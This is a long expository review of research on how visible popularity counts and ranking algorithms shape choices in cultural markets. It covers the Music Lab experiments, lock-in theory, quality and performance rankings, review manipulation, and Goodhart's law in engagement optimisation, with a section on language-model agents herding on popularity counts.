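The first visitors to a Music Lab world chose from 48 unfamiliar titles with no guidance, so many missed the best songs and downloaded mediocre ones. Later visitors mostly tried songs that were already popular, and over time more of these were good. The download counts led later visitors to repeat some of the early visitors' chance choices, but also helped them find songs they liked.

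Van de Rijt's rank correlations are compatible with the finding that success was unpredictable. Salganik and his co-authors measured differences in market share, whereas a rank correlation ignores how far apart the songs are. The best song could rank first in two worlds with 8 percent of downloads in one and 20 percent in the other. Van de Rijt accepts that influence exaggerates the differences between songs and disputes only that it permanently puts worse songs ahead of better ones.

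### A false lead of 93 percent

None of the earlier experiments had run until popularity settled, so van de Rijt ran a new one with 5,068 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They answered seven questions with two options each. Some were matters of taste, such as wallpaper, music and modern art, and others were about a visual puzzle, environmental proposals or fictional election candidates. Van de Rijt chose pairs that divided opinion, because influence should be strongest there. In the control group, the less popular option, A, got 31 to 41 percent of the choices.

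About 3,460 other participants saw counts of earlier choices, which began with a false lead for A. The counts started at 100 to 138 for A and 7 to 9 for B, giving A about 93 percent. The first hundred participants chose A about half the time, and the next hundred somewhat less often. After that, a majority chose B on every question. Over the whole run, A got between 34 and 43 percent, and only one of the seven results differed significantly from the control group's.

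This is the most direct evidence for self-correction, but the false lead consisted of fewer than 150 votes. Suppose A starts with a lead of 110 to 8 and 40 percent of newcomers choose A. The totals become equal after about 510 newcomers. If A starts with a lead of 11,000 to 800 and the same percentage choose A, it takes about 51,000. The totals on a large, long-established website could therefore remain misleading for years. Van de Rijt notes that even a temporary distortion can bring large profits to someone who can manipulate the counts.

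Another version of the experiment made the unpopular option harder to find. Each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded A for the newcomer as well. Let x be A's share so far and a the chance that somebody who sees both options picks A. The chance that the next recorded choice is A is then

x² + 2x(1 − x)a,

which is greater than x whenever a is greater than one half. A small majority among the people who can still choose is thus enough to drive B out entirely. On two of the seven questions, with the false counts on display, 54 and 55 percent of those people chose A, and van de Rijt observed lock-in. On the other five, the figure was between 35 and 43 percent.

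Van de Rijt concludes that bad hits last mainly because people never come across the alternatives, much less because they want to follow a crowd. Music Lab lies between the two versions of this experiment because every song was on the page, but the average participant tried fewer than four.

### When a small lead is enough

In other experiments, majorities for an inferior option did last. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) offers a condition that accounts for both outcomes.

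The theory covers choices between two options, where A is the option people choose less often when both are equally popular. The influence curve f gives the probability f(x) that the next person chooses A when A has a share x of the choices so far. If f(x) is greater than x, A's share tends to rise, and if f(x) is smaller, the share tends to fall. For example, if A has 80 percent of past choices but gets only 60 percent of new ones, its share drifts down. The share can settle only where f(x) equals x, and only if small deviations in either direction correct themselves.

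Lock-in is possible if and only if the curve somewhere satisfies f(x) > x > 0.5. On a graph with A's popularity along the horizontal axis, this lock-in region is the triangle above the diagonal in the right-hand half. (In the urn model, two songs with equal conversion rates produce a curve that ends up on the diagonal itself, which is why their shares could settle almost anywhere.)

Most theories of influence assume that the curve rises smoothly, so that a majority of 51 percent has almost the same effect as a tie. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think that many people respond to which option is ahead, regardless of the margin. Some may simply follow the majority, and a website can produce the same effect by displaying the leading option more prominently. The curve then jumps at x = 0.5. The marginal majority effect, M, is the size of that jump. The difference in appeal, d, is the chance of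 choosing B minus the chance of choosing A when the two are level. When A has just taken the lead, the chance that the next person chooses it is

(1 − d)/2 + M/2 = 0.5 + (M − d)/2.

If M is greater than d, this is more than one half, so the curve enters the lock-in region immediately to the right of the middle.

Suppose d is 0.1, so people choose A 45 percent of the time and B 55 percent when the two are level. Assume also that the curve is flat except for the jump.

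| | M = 0.2 | M = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A when B leads | 35% | 42.5% |
| Chance of choosing A when they are level | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of choosing A when A leads | 55% | 47.5% |
| Possible long-run shares of A | 35% or 55% | 42.5% |

With M = 0.2, A can keep a lead with 55 percent of choices. With M = 0.05, people choose A less than half the time even when it leads, so A eventually loses its lead and ends up with 42.5 percent.

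Lock-in is possible in the first case but far from certain. Each time the options are level, there is about an 8 percent chance that A takes the lead and never loses it, and about a 25 percent chance that B does. Otherwise they become level again. A therefore wins permanently in about 24 percent of worlds. If the rest of the curve is not flat the figure can be different, but Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove a lower limit for any curve of this type:

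P(lock-in) ≥ 2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M].

For M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, this gives 13 percent.

A jump larger than d is enough for lock-in but not required, because a smooth curve can also enter the lock-in region if it is steep enough. In an example from a 2024 preprint of the paper by Gelastopoulos and colleagues, such a curve leads nearly everyone to choose the same option. That resembles competition between technologies, where each new user makes a product more useful to the others. A jump can explain a less extreme outcome, in which a mediocre option keeps 55 percent of the choices indefinitely.

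### The test on three sets of data

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments. Seven came from van de Rijt's Mechanical Turk study. Another 20 came from a study by Macy and others, in which American Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with statements on social issues. Participants learned which party's members had agreed more so far, but not by how much. In this study, lock-in meant the party naturally less inclined to support a statement ended up supporting it more. The remaining 30 were trivia questions with two possible answers, from an experiment by Frey and van de Rijt.

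According to the preprint, M was greater than d for 28 questions, and lock-in occurred in at least one world for 27 of them. It also occurred for 5 of the other 29 questions. This account fits the differences between the experiments. The political statements had large jumps and moderate differences in appeal, and an inferior majority appeared for 19 of the 20. Van de Rijt's study also had jumps, but the questions with large jumps happened to have large differences in appeal too. Lock-in might have occurred there if he had paired more evenly matched options.

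This is a good result for such a simple rule, though the test is easier to pass than it sounds. Because data were limited, Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated M by comparing choices when A had 40 to 50 percent with choices when it had 50 to 60 percent, so a curve that rises steeply but smoothly through the middle would look like a jump. They also counted lock-in whenever A was ahead at the end of a world, and some of those leads might have disappeared if the experiment had continued. The political experiment guaranteed a jump, because its participants could not tell a narrow majority from a wide one. Gelastopoulos and colleagues did get similar results when they used separate parts of the data to estimate the curves and to look for lock-in.

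Self-correction restores what people would have chosen independently, so it improves accuracy only where independent choices are accurate. The trivia questions had correct answers, but for consistency the researchers defined A as the answer that fewer people gave on their own, whether or not it was correct. If most people choosing alone get a geometry question wrong, a self-correcting process will return the crowd to the wrong answer.

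The theory also covers only two options. On Music Lab, a song could lead with less than a tenth of all downloads and could overtake the other 47 one at a time. These theorems do not establish whether a small jump each time one song overtakes another would produce lock-in among 48 songs.

### Thirteen populations of language models

The self-correction on Music Lab depended on listeners resisting the counts often enough. To test whether language models would too, Hashemi and colleagues ran the Music Lab design separately with 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model played 12,960 separate participants, or agents, with different ages, countries and favourite kinds of music. One independent world had 1,440 agents. Another 16 worlds had 720 agents each and showed counts beside the titles. Eight of these listed the titles in random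 order, and the other eight sorted them by count.

Each agent read 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics of those four and decided which of them to recommend. Every recommendation added one to the song's count. The songs were newly made with a music generator, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

To measure how far a world moved from independent choice, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

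D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ its share in the independent world. D is zero if all the shares match. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the Music Lab participants with counts alone, and about four times with a sorted list. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with the sorted list, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far.

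More capable models diverged less. The rank correlation between divergence and a model's score on a general capability index was −0.85 with the sorted list and −0.55 with counts alone, though the second narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Models that reason at length before answering also diverged less, but most of them had high capability scores, so the effects of reasoning and capability can't be separated with only 13 models. More capable models than any of the 13 were available by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, and they would diverge less if the trend continues. Hashemi and colleagues expect this for simple tasks, but they warn that agents that can talk to each other or gain by agreeing may influence each other more strongly.

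A model that diverged less did not necessarily correct itself. Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's comparison of earlier and later halves, following a 2022 version of that work. The human rankings moved towards the independent order in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' rankings moved towards it in some worlds and away from it in others, and with a sorted list the average change was close to zero. The choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted later popularity better than the independent shares did for all 13 models with a sorted list, and for 12 of them with counts alone. Music Lab's human participants showed this pattern only with the sorted list.

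List position does not explain why the models relied more heavily on counts. When the order was random and no counts were visible, most models picked titles about equally often from every part of the list, while human visitors favoured certain positions. Some of the apparent human herding in experiment 2 was therefore probably a habit of clicking near the top. Hashemi and colleagues infer that their comparison may understate how much more the models responded to popularity itself.

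However, the tasks also differed, so the gap may not be entirely a difference between people and models. Music Lab's participants listened to songs, while the agents read lyrics, which may have given them less reason to disagree with the crowd. The agents also saw the counts again while deciding what to recommend, and other people's recommendations could seem more relevant to someone recommending a song than to someone choosing a free download. Every agent had to examine four songs, whereas the median human visitor listened to one. Allowing the agents to examine 12 reduced both divergence and unpredictability, although the main pattern remained.

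With 720 agents per world, the experiment also could not rule out a later correction. For these reasons, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark. They say a proper comparison would need human participants to do the same task with the same lyrics.

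## What happens when items are ranked by popularity

When a website sorts items by popularity, the order affects which items visitors notice. Visitors choose mostly from what they notice, and their choices determine the next order. Munich's website for participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and support ways to spend public money, lets visitors sort proposals by number of comments. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes the result as a loop in which comments move a proposal up the list, its higher position brings more readers, and those readers leave more comments.

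Suppose proposal A is ranked above proposal B because it has 11 comments and B has 10. The top position gets twice as many readers as the one below it, and 5% of each proposal's readers leave a comment. After 600 more readers, A has 31 comments and B has 20. A new visitor could easily take A's lead as evidence that A is better, even though it grew from a difference of one comment.

The loop can start even if no item is better than any other. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulated users who reacted to posts at random. When posts were ranked by popularity, a post's early reactions still correlated strongly with its later visibility. The correlation was close to zero under collaborative filtering, which recommends to each user what similar users liked.

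Personalised lists may therefore weaken the loop, because items no longer compete for one top position that everybody sees. In a trial at a news service, reported in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), readers with personalised recommendations clicked on articles that were less popular, on average, than those the control group clicked on. But personalisation does not always help. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), a study of YouTube Music's homepage, notes that ranking models built to maximise satisfaction tend to favour popular and familiar music more strongly as they grow more complex.

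### Choosing by rank or by quality

To find out whether a popularity ranking leads people to good items, researchers need to know how good each item is, so they have mostly used models, in which they can set the quality themselves. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) simulated a market of 1,000 items with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. An item's quality determines how likely people are to choose it when they cannot see its popularity, so "quality" means much the same as the independent share.

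All items start with the same count, and people choose one after another. With probability β, a person chooses from the popularity ranking. Otherwise the person chooses by quality, so that an item of quality 0.8 is twice as likely to be picked as one of quality 0.4. Each choice adds one to the item's count. A person who uses the ranking picks the item at rank r with probability

P(r) = r^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + 1000^(−α)).

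The exponent α represents the effort of exploring and is unrelated to the α of the urn model. If α is 0, people who use the ranking are equally likely to pick any item. The larger α is, the more they favor items near the top.

Ciampaglia and colleagues measured the average quality of everything people chose. If everyone chooses by quality, the average is 2/3. If everyone chooses by the popularity ranking, it is 1/2, the same as for random picks, because quality never affects the popularity counts. For cases in between, they ran 100 simulations of 100 million choices each.

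| Exploration cost α | Ranking-based choices that go to the top item | Ranking-based choices that go to the top five | β that gives the highest average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 31% | about 0.3 |
| 3 | 83% | 99% | 0 |

The ranking helps only near α = 1. People who choose by quality spread their choices over all 1,000 items, many of them mediocre, so the average quality of their choices is only 0.67. If the ranking were in perfect order of quality, people who used it with α = 1 would average 0.87. With α = 0 they ignore the order, so even a good ranking doesn't help them. With α = 3 nearly all of them choose from the top five, and those items may have reached the top because of a few lucky early choices.

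Even at its best, the ranking raises the average quality of choices only slightly. If 70 percent of choices have an average quality of 0.67 and the other 30 percent average at most 0.87, the overall average cannot exceed 0.73. Using the ranking never makes popularity a more accurate guide to quality, although the agreement between the popularity and quality orders declines little until β is large.

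The model may understate the value of rankings, however, because it assumes that people who choose by quality can search the whole catalogue without effort, which real customers cannot do. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate α from how quickly clicks decline down the page and then decide how much weight to give popularity.

### Comparing a few items

Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, give people a more realistic task, in which each person looks at K items and picks the best. The items come from the popularity ranking by the same rule as before, so popular items appear more often when α is higher. Gaeta and colleagues ask how large K must be to guarantee that the popularity order ends up matching the quality order, whatever happens early on.

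If α is 0, comparing two items at a time is enough for the best item to get the most choices in the long run. This is because every pair is equally likely to be compared, and the best item wins every comparison it is in.

A mild preference for popular items makes the task much harder. Suppose there are 100 films, with α = 0.5 and K = 2, and the second-best film is ranked first and the best film second. The second-best film appears in more pairs and loses only when paired with the best film, which is rare. It gets about 10 percent of all choices and the best film gets 7.5 percent, so the second-best film stays first. Gaeta and colleagues calculate that each person would have to compare about nine films to rule this out.

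For any α above 0 and up to 1, the required K grows without limit as the catalogue grows. When α is above 1, K stays bounded and eventually falls back to two, because the leading films appear together so often that people notice which is better. But the winning film then gets most of the choices.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ciampaglia and colleagues, who found that popularity helped only near α = 1. The two models differ in how people choose and in what counts as success. Gaeta and colleagues require the whole order to be right, so a swap between the two best items counts as a failure, even though it barely changes the average quality of what people choose. With ten items, α = 1 and K = 2, the market can settle into four orders, which differ only in the top three places. If the items were films, audiences would hardly notice such an error, but the maker of the best one could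 lose a great deal.

A few people who take whatever is most popular can keep a worse item in first place. If everyone else compares two items picked at random from 100, one such person in 5,000 is enough to let the second-best item stay first. When the lists favour popular items and half of all people take the bestseller, the other half cannot guarantee the right order, however much they compare.

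Both models assume that everyone would rank the items the same way. When Gaeta and colleagues gave groups of users different tastes, one ranking could not suit every group, and the average quality of choices, judged by each group's own tastes, tended to fall as the number of groups grew.

### How long a bad leader lasts

Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, add the influence of friends and other contacts. In their model, users divide their attention among channels such as those on YouTube. A user's attention to a channel is

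attention = s × contacts' engagement + b × popularity + g × quality,

where the weights s, b and g add up to one. Attention is the probability that the user views or likes the channel's content in the next period. Popularity is the channel's share of all such engagement in the current period.

If quality has no weight (g = 0), one channel eventually gets all the engagement and keeps it forever. Any channel with at least one engaged user at the start could win, if influence can travel between any two users. If g is above 0, no monopoly is permanent, and over a long enough time each channel's average popularity does not depend on how the market began.

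In this model, even a poor channel's monopoly eventually ends as long as quality has some weight, but it can last a very long time. Its expected length is roughly proportional to 1/g, so reducing g, the weight of quality, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes it last about ten times as long. In a simulation with 500 users and five channels, popularity followed quality closely when g was 0.8, but a poorer channel sometimes became very popular when g was 0.1.

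Ravazzi and colleagues suggest that platforms reserve some exposure for every channel regardless of its popularity. If η is the reserved share, the length of a monopoly becomes roughly proportional to 1/(g + η). This would shorten the monopolies of good and bad channels alike.

The study also examined 21 French news channels on YouTube from June 2020 to July 2023. Each channel's share of weekly views fluctuated, but for most channels the running average levelled off, as the model predicts. This is weak evidence for the model, because a running average changes less and less each week whatever produces the data. The data also included no measure of quality, so they cannot show whether good channels did better.

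### Ranking by expected downloads

A platform that records both how many people try each item and how many choose it doesn't have to sort by popularity. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) proposed an alternative called the performance ranking and tested it on a simulated Music Lab. Visitors still see the download counts, but the counts alone no longer determine the order.

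The performance ranking is the order expected to produce the most downloads from the next listen. In the urn model, pᵢ is the probability that the next listener tries song i, which depends on the song's position, title and downloads so far, and cᵢ is the song's conversion rate. The algorithm looks for the order with the largest value of

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ.

Fifty songs can appear in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ different orders, far too many to try. But Abeliuk and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best one quickly. If λ is the number of downloads per listen that the best order achieves, and wᵢ is the combined weight of a song's title and downloads, the best order sorts the songs by

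wᵢ(cᵢ − λ).

A song therefore gets a high position if many people are inclined to click on it and an above-average share of them keep it. A song with a catchy title that few listeners keep gets a strongly negative score and goes to the bottom, where it attracts the fewest wasted listens.

The site does not know the conversion rates in advance, so it estimates them as it goes along. If a fraction c₀ of m test listeners kept song i, and the song has since had sᵢ listens and dᵢ downloads, the estimate is

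(m × c₀ + dᵢ) / (m + sᵢ).

If 4 of 10 test listeners keep a song and visitors then download it in 41 of 90 listens, the song's estimated conversion rate rises from 40 to 45 percent. Popular songs get more listens, so the estimates of their conversion rates become more precise.

This works only if a song's conversion rate doesn't depend on its position or download count. A person who clicked because the song was in first place must be as likely to download it as one who clicked because they liked the title. Krumme and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, but the third Music Lab experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Abeliuk and colleagues say that social influence would still increase downloads if popularity made people like a song more. But the estimates would then measure popularity as well as quality.

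They also justify the method by citing the 2006 Music Lab paper's measure of quality, but that measure was the independent share, and the formula estimates the conversion rate.

If the site knows the true conversion rates, the expected number of downloads per listen never falls over time under the performance ranking. Listens gradually shift towards songs that people keep, as they did in Krumme and colleagues' long simulation. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that a site using this ranking can expect more downloads if it shows the counts than it could expect from any ranking without them.

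The proof does not cover the comparison with a popularity ranking that also shows counts, so Abeliuk and colleagues ran 400 simulations of 20,000 listens for each setting. The performance ranking produced substantially more downloads than the popularity ranking. When titles were unrelated to conversion rates, the best song got the most downloads every time, about ten times as many as any other song. When the best songs had the least attractive titles, one of the four best got the most downloads, though not always the same one. Success was at least as unequal as under the popularity ranking, but a mediocre song was much less likely to become a hit.

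Abeliuk and colleagues think the popularity ranking does worse because it uses the download counts twice, once as a number beside each song and again to set the song's position.

### Ranking by conversion rate alone

The performance ranking requires estimates of how attractive each item is and how visible each position is. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2018) studies a simpler method, the quality ranking, which sorts items by conversion rate. It proves that if the site knows these rates, the item with the highest rate eventually takes the entire market.

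A song's growth in the urn model depends on its visibility multiplied by its conversion rate. Suppose the top position is twice as visible as the second, and songs X and Y have conversion rates of 30 and 50 percent. If X is ahead on a page sorted by popularity, the products are 60 for X (2 × 30) and 50 for Y, so X keeps growing faster even though people like Y more. On a page sorted by conversion rate, Y is at the top from the start, the products are 100 for Y and 30 for X, and social influence then increases the better song's lead.

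The quality ranking can also do better than the performance ranking, which optimizes only for the next listen. In one of Van Hentenryck and colleagues' examples, the best of three products has an unattractive title. The performance ranking puts the second-best product on top because more people will click on it, and this yields 0.463 expected purchases from the first visitor, compared with 0.458 under the quality ranking. But over two visitors, the quality ranking yields 0.975 expected purchases and the performance ranking 0.946. The quality ranking makes the first visitor more likely to buy the best product, and that purchase makes the second visitor more likely to try it.

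A monopoly is the best outcome only by the standard used in the model, the probability that the next trial leads to a purchase. In the model, each product's conversion rate is the same for everybody, and the same product can sell without limit. Real listeners have different tastes, and after downloading a song they usually want a different one.

### The test with science stories

*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) tested the quality ranking, but not the performance ranking, on 1,621 people recruited through Google advertisements. Each participant saw a list of ten science stories, read one and decided whether to recommend it. The site randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the page, each with four worlds of about 100 people. In two versions, a bar beside each story showed how many recommendations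 it had.

| Version of the page | Average share of the most recommended story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by recommendations, bars visible | 50% | 0.57 |
| Sorted by conversion rate, bars visible | 35% | 0.52 |
| Sorted by conversion rate, no bars | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random order, no bars | 19% | 0.35 |

On the pages sorted by recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds. Two of the winners had low conversion rates, and each had been the first story recommended in its world. On the pages sorted by conversion rate with bars, "Chips that mimic the brain" won in two worlds and "To Sleep, Perchance to Clean" in the other two. These two stories had similar conversion rates.

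Unpredictability was significantly lower when the site sorted by conversion rate than by recommendations (p < 0.01), even though both versions showed the bars. The bars may still have made outcomes somewhat less predictable. The difference from a random order without bars was not significant (p = 0.066), but Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 16 worlds per version to detect a difference of that size.

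The comparison also favoured the quality ranking in a way that a real platform could not reproduce. To get better estimates, the researchers combined the conversion rates from all 16 worlds, so every world with the quality ranking had the same order at any given moment. Sharing an order makes the worlds more alike, and any error in it would appear in all of them and so not count as unpredictability. A real platform has only one world to learn from, and early mistakes there can affect which items it learns about.

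The experiment did provide a check on the assumption about conversion rates. None of the ten stories had a rate that differed significantly between positions or between versions of the page. But each story had only about 40 readers per version on average, so the check could easily have missed a difference of ten or even fifteen percentage points.

### What people make when they can see what is popular

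All these models and experiments use a fixed set of items. In real markets, writers and musicians can see what sells, which may change what they make next. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,008 people who drew black-and-white pictures on a 16-by-16 grid.

Each participant saw up to 12 recent pictures, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its squares and added the result to the collection. The researchers told them to make a picture that later participants would pick. There were 128 separate chains of 60 pictures each. In half of them, participants could see how often earlier participants had picked each picture. Each of these chains had a matching chain that began with the same picture but showed no counts.

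Visible counts made the collections less diverse in the pictures' ancestry, their individual squares and what they seemed to depict. The chains also moved away from their starting pictures more slowly. A separate group of 486 people rated the pictures and found roughly the first 48 in a chain less beautiful and less creative when counts were visible.

Participants who saw counts picked popular pictures more often. A statistical model of their choices suggests that these picks mostly replaced random ones, and that people relied on their own judgment about as much as before. They also made more cautious changes. The odds that they turned a picture into something fundamentally different were 16 percent lower, and the odds that they extended an existing pattern were 18 percent higher. Gautheron and colleagues note that this may be partly because participants who saw counts tended to start from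 different pictures.

The disadvantage shrank towards the end of the chains and may have reversed, although the reversal could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold editors make faster progress while a picture is poor, because most changes improve it, but that cautious editing protects a picture once it is good and most changes would make it worse. If they are right, visible popularity slows the development of a new art form but helps preserve what an established one has achieved. Testing this would require longer chains.

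### Manipulated ratings

Sellers can also change the figures directly. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* warns that sorting proposals by comments rewards anyone who can manufacture comments. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated how much harm one dishonest reviewer can do. In their model, each of 50 items has a fixed quality, which honest users rate from one to five stars with some random error. Users are more likely to review items with a high average rating, so popularity in this model means the displayed average, not a count.

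The dishonest reviewer submits only two ratings, the maximum for the worst item and the minimum for the best. The damage was greatest when the items had no earlier reviews and almost disappeared when each had five to ten, largely because a single rating changes an average less when there are more reviews. If an item deserves two stars, one five-star review gives it an average of 5.0 when it has no other reviews, 3.0 when it has two honest ones and about 2.3 when it has ten. A high average then attracts more reviewers, who correct it if they are honest, but until they do, the item ranks higher than it should and the others get less attention.

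Fujisaki and Yang also state that two well-chosen ratings do more harm than false ratings for many items. They argue that this is because popularity feedback depends on differences between items, and a broad attack reduces those differences. This is plausible, but the paper does not include the data for the comparison.

Some users in the simulation were contrarians, who preferred to review items with low averages. When they made up 10 percent of users, the attack did much less harm, and raising their share further helped little. Contrarians were better at stopping the worst item from rising than at restoring the best one. Fujisaki and Yang suggest that platforms should give popularity little weight until an item has a minimum number of honest reviews. A platform that cannot tell honest reviews from false ones would struggle to apply this rule, because an attacker with many accounts could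 supply the minimum itself. The simulation included only one attacker, so it does not show how many reviews would be enough against a coordinated group.

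## Optimising engagement in place of value

A popularity ranking sorts items by choices people have already made. Large platforms also predict each user's engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares, and show the items with the highest predicted engagement first. Engagement then becomes the target of the whole system, so any gap between engagement and value affects everything users see.

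Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the published code of the social network X, formerly Twitter. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts. For each one it predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and combines them into a score:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₁₅P₁₅.

The weights w determine which behaviour the system rewards, but X has not published the values it uses. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analyst who found some weights in a file published with an earlier release in 2023. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, so a 2 percent chance of a reply counted for more than a 50 percent chance of a like. People reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they enjoy.

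### The proxy-objective problem

Let V be the value of an item to a user. Of the several meanings of quality, the closest here is considered liking, or what the user would want to see after thinking about it. A platform can't observe V directly, so it maximises a measure M that depends on V and on other things:

M = f(V, E, S, Z).

E is the item's exposure, including its position on the page. S is social influence, and Z is everything else that affects behaviour, such as a catchy title. M contains information about V because people usually engage more with things they value. But a system that maximises M gains just as much from a rise in E, S or Z as from a rise in V.

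This can go wrong in two ways. First, the system may select the wrong items, because the item with the highest M owes its score to something other than V. On Music Lab, "This Upcoming Winter" did well mainly because its title attracted clicks.

The system may also change the world in a way that raises measured engagement (M) but not value (V). When Salganik and Watts gave unpopular songs false download counts, some of those songs then got more real downloads, although the music had not changed.

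When software predicts engagement separately for each person who sees a post, as X's does, a post doesn't score higher just because more people have seen it. But the post's position and visible counts can still affect the behaviour the software learns from.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control events. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The examples below apply them to an imaginary music site that tries to maximise listening time.

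| Variant | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The items with the highest M also tend to have the largest errors in their favour | The top song is good, but it also had a lucky start |
| Extremal | At very high values of M, the usual relation between M and V no longer holds | Listening time normally reflects enjoyment, but the longest sessions come from people who have fallen asleep |
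| Causal | The site does something that raises M without raising V | The site starts another song automatically when one ends |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own purposes | A band pays people to leave its songs playing |

The regressional and extremal variants can occur when a system only selects from existing items. In the causal variant, the platform itself changes something. The adversarial variant involves other people, who may exploit any of the other three weaknesses.

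A platform testing its measure can look for selection errors in past data by asking users what they thought of the highest-scoring items. But past data are much less useful for predicting what will happen once the site plays songs automatically, or once bands learn what raises a song's rank.

### Choosing the top item of a thousand

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, M is V plus random noise. Suppose that V and M both follow a normal distribution, that we measure each in standard deviations from its average, and that the correlation between them is ρ. An item with a score of m then has an expected value of ρ × m. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so if a platform picks the item with the highest score,

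expected V of the chosen item = 3.24 × ρ.

In the fourth Music Lab experiment, the correlation between popularity and independent share was 0.82 when the counts shown were true and about 0.42 when they were inverted.

| Correlation between M and V | Expected V of the chosen item | Approximate rank by V of an item this good | Chance that the chosen item is worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1st | practically none |
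| 0.82 | 2.7 | 4th | less than 0.01% |
| 0.42 | 1.4 | 87th | about 7% |
| 0 | 0 | 500th | 50% |

These correlations describe 48 songs and their independent shares. Nobody has shown that engagement and value have either correlation on a real platform.

With normal distributions, even a poor measure is better than none, and selecting from more items still helps. The highest of a million scores averages 4.86, so at a correlation of 0.42 the chosen item has an expected value of 2.0, compared with 1.4 when choosing from a thousand. But the gap between its score and its expected value grows from 1.9 to 2.8, so a platform that takes the score literally will overestimate the item's value by more.

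*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that the regressional variant is the easiest to deal with. The platform can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to reduce its expectations. In this example, though, it would have to reduce every score by the same factor, so the order would stay the same and it would still choose the same top item.

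The result also depends heavily on the normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of strong optimisation depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose five of the 1,000 items are rumours, which get far more engagement than any of the others. The top item is then always a rumour, however well M tracks V among the remaining 995. If rumours are of average value, selecting the top item is no better than picking at random, and if they are worse than average, it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these outcomes the weak and the strong Goodhart's law.

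Engagement on real platforms is not normally distributed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected posts from users' feeds in 2023. Half of the posts in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes or fewer, but the average was 13,212. This makes the reassuring figures in the table hard to rely on, though it does not show that the most popular posts were bad, since value could be just as unevenly distributed.

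### If nobody saw what others chose

Hiding a platform's counts may not solve the problem, because what people choose alone may differ from what they value. The correlation of 0.82 is only between popularity and independent choices. Suppose that independent choices have a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure) with considered liking, and that social influence adds unrelated errors. Popularity would then correlate with value at about 0.6 × 0.82, or 0.49, with true counts and at about 0.25 with inverted ones.

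The top item of 1,000 would have an expected value of 0.8 with inverted counts and 1.6 with true ones. Without social influence it would be 1.9, still far below the best item's 3.2. The remaining gap comes from things people do on their own, such as clicking on a misleading title or judging too quickly.

A personalised feed can also optimise for engagement without visible counts, by using a user's past behaviour to predict which posts that user will find hard to ignore.

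### Impulse and considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

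Their model applies this to a user who looks at one item after another on a platform. The user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a deliberate side, "system 2". Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of system 2 as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities.

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere during the same time.
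- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- p is the probability that an item makes system 1 go on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

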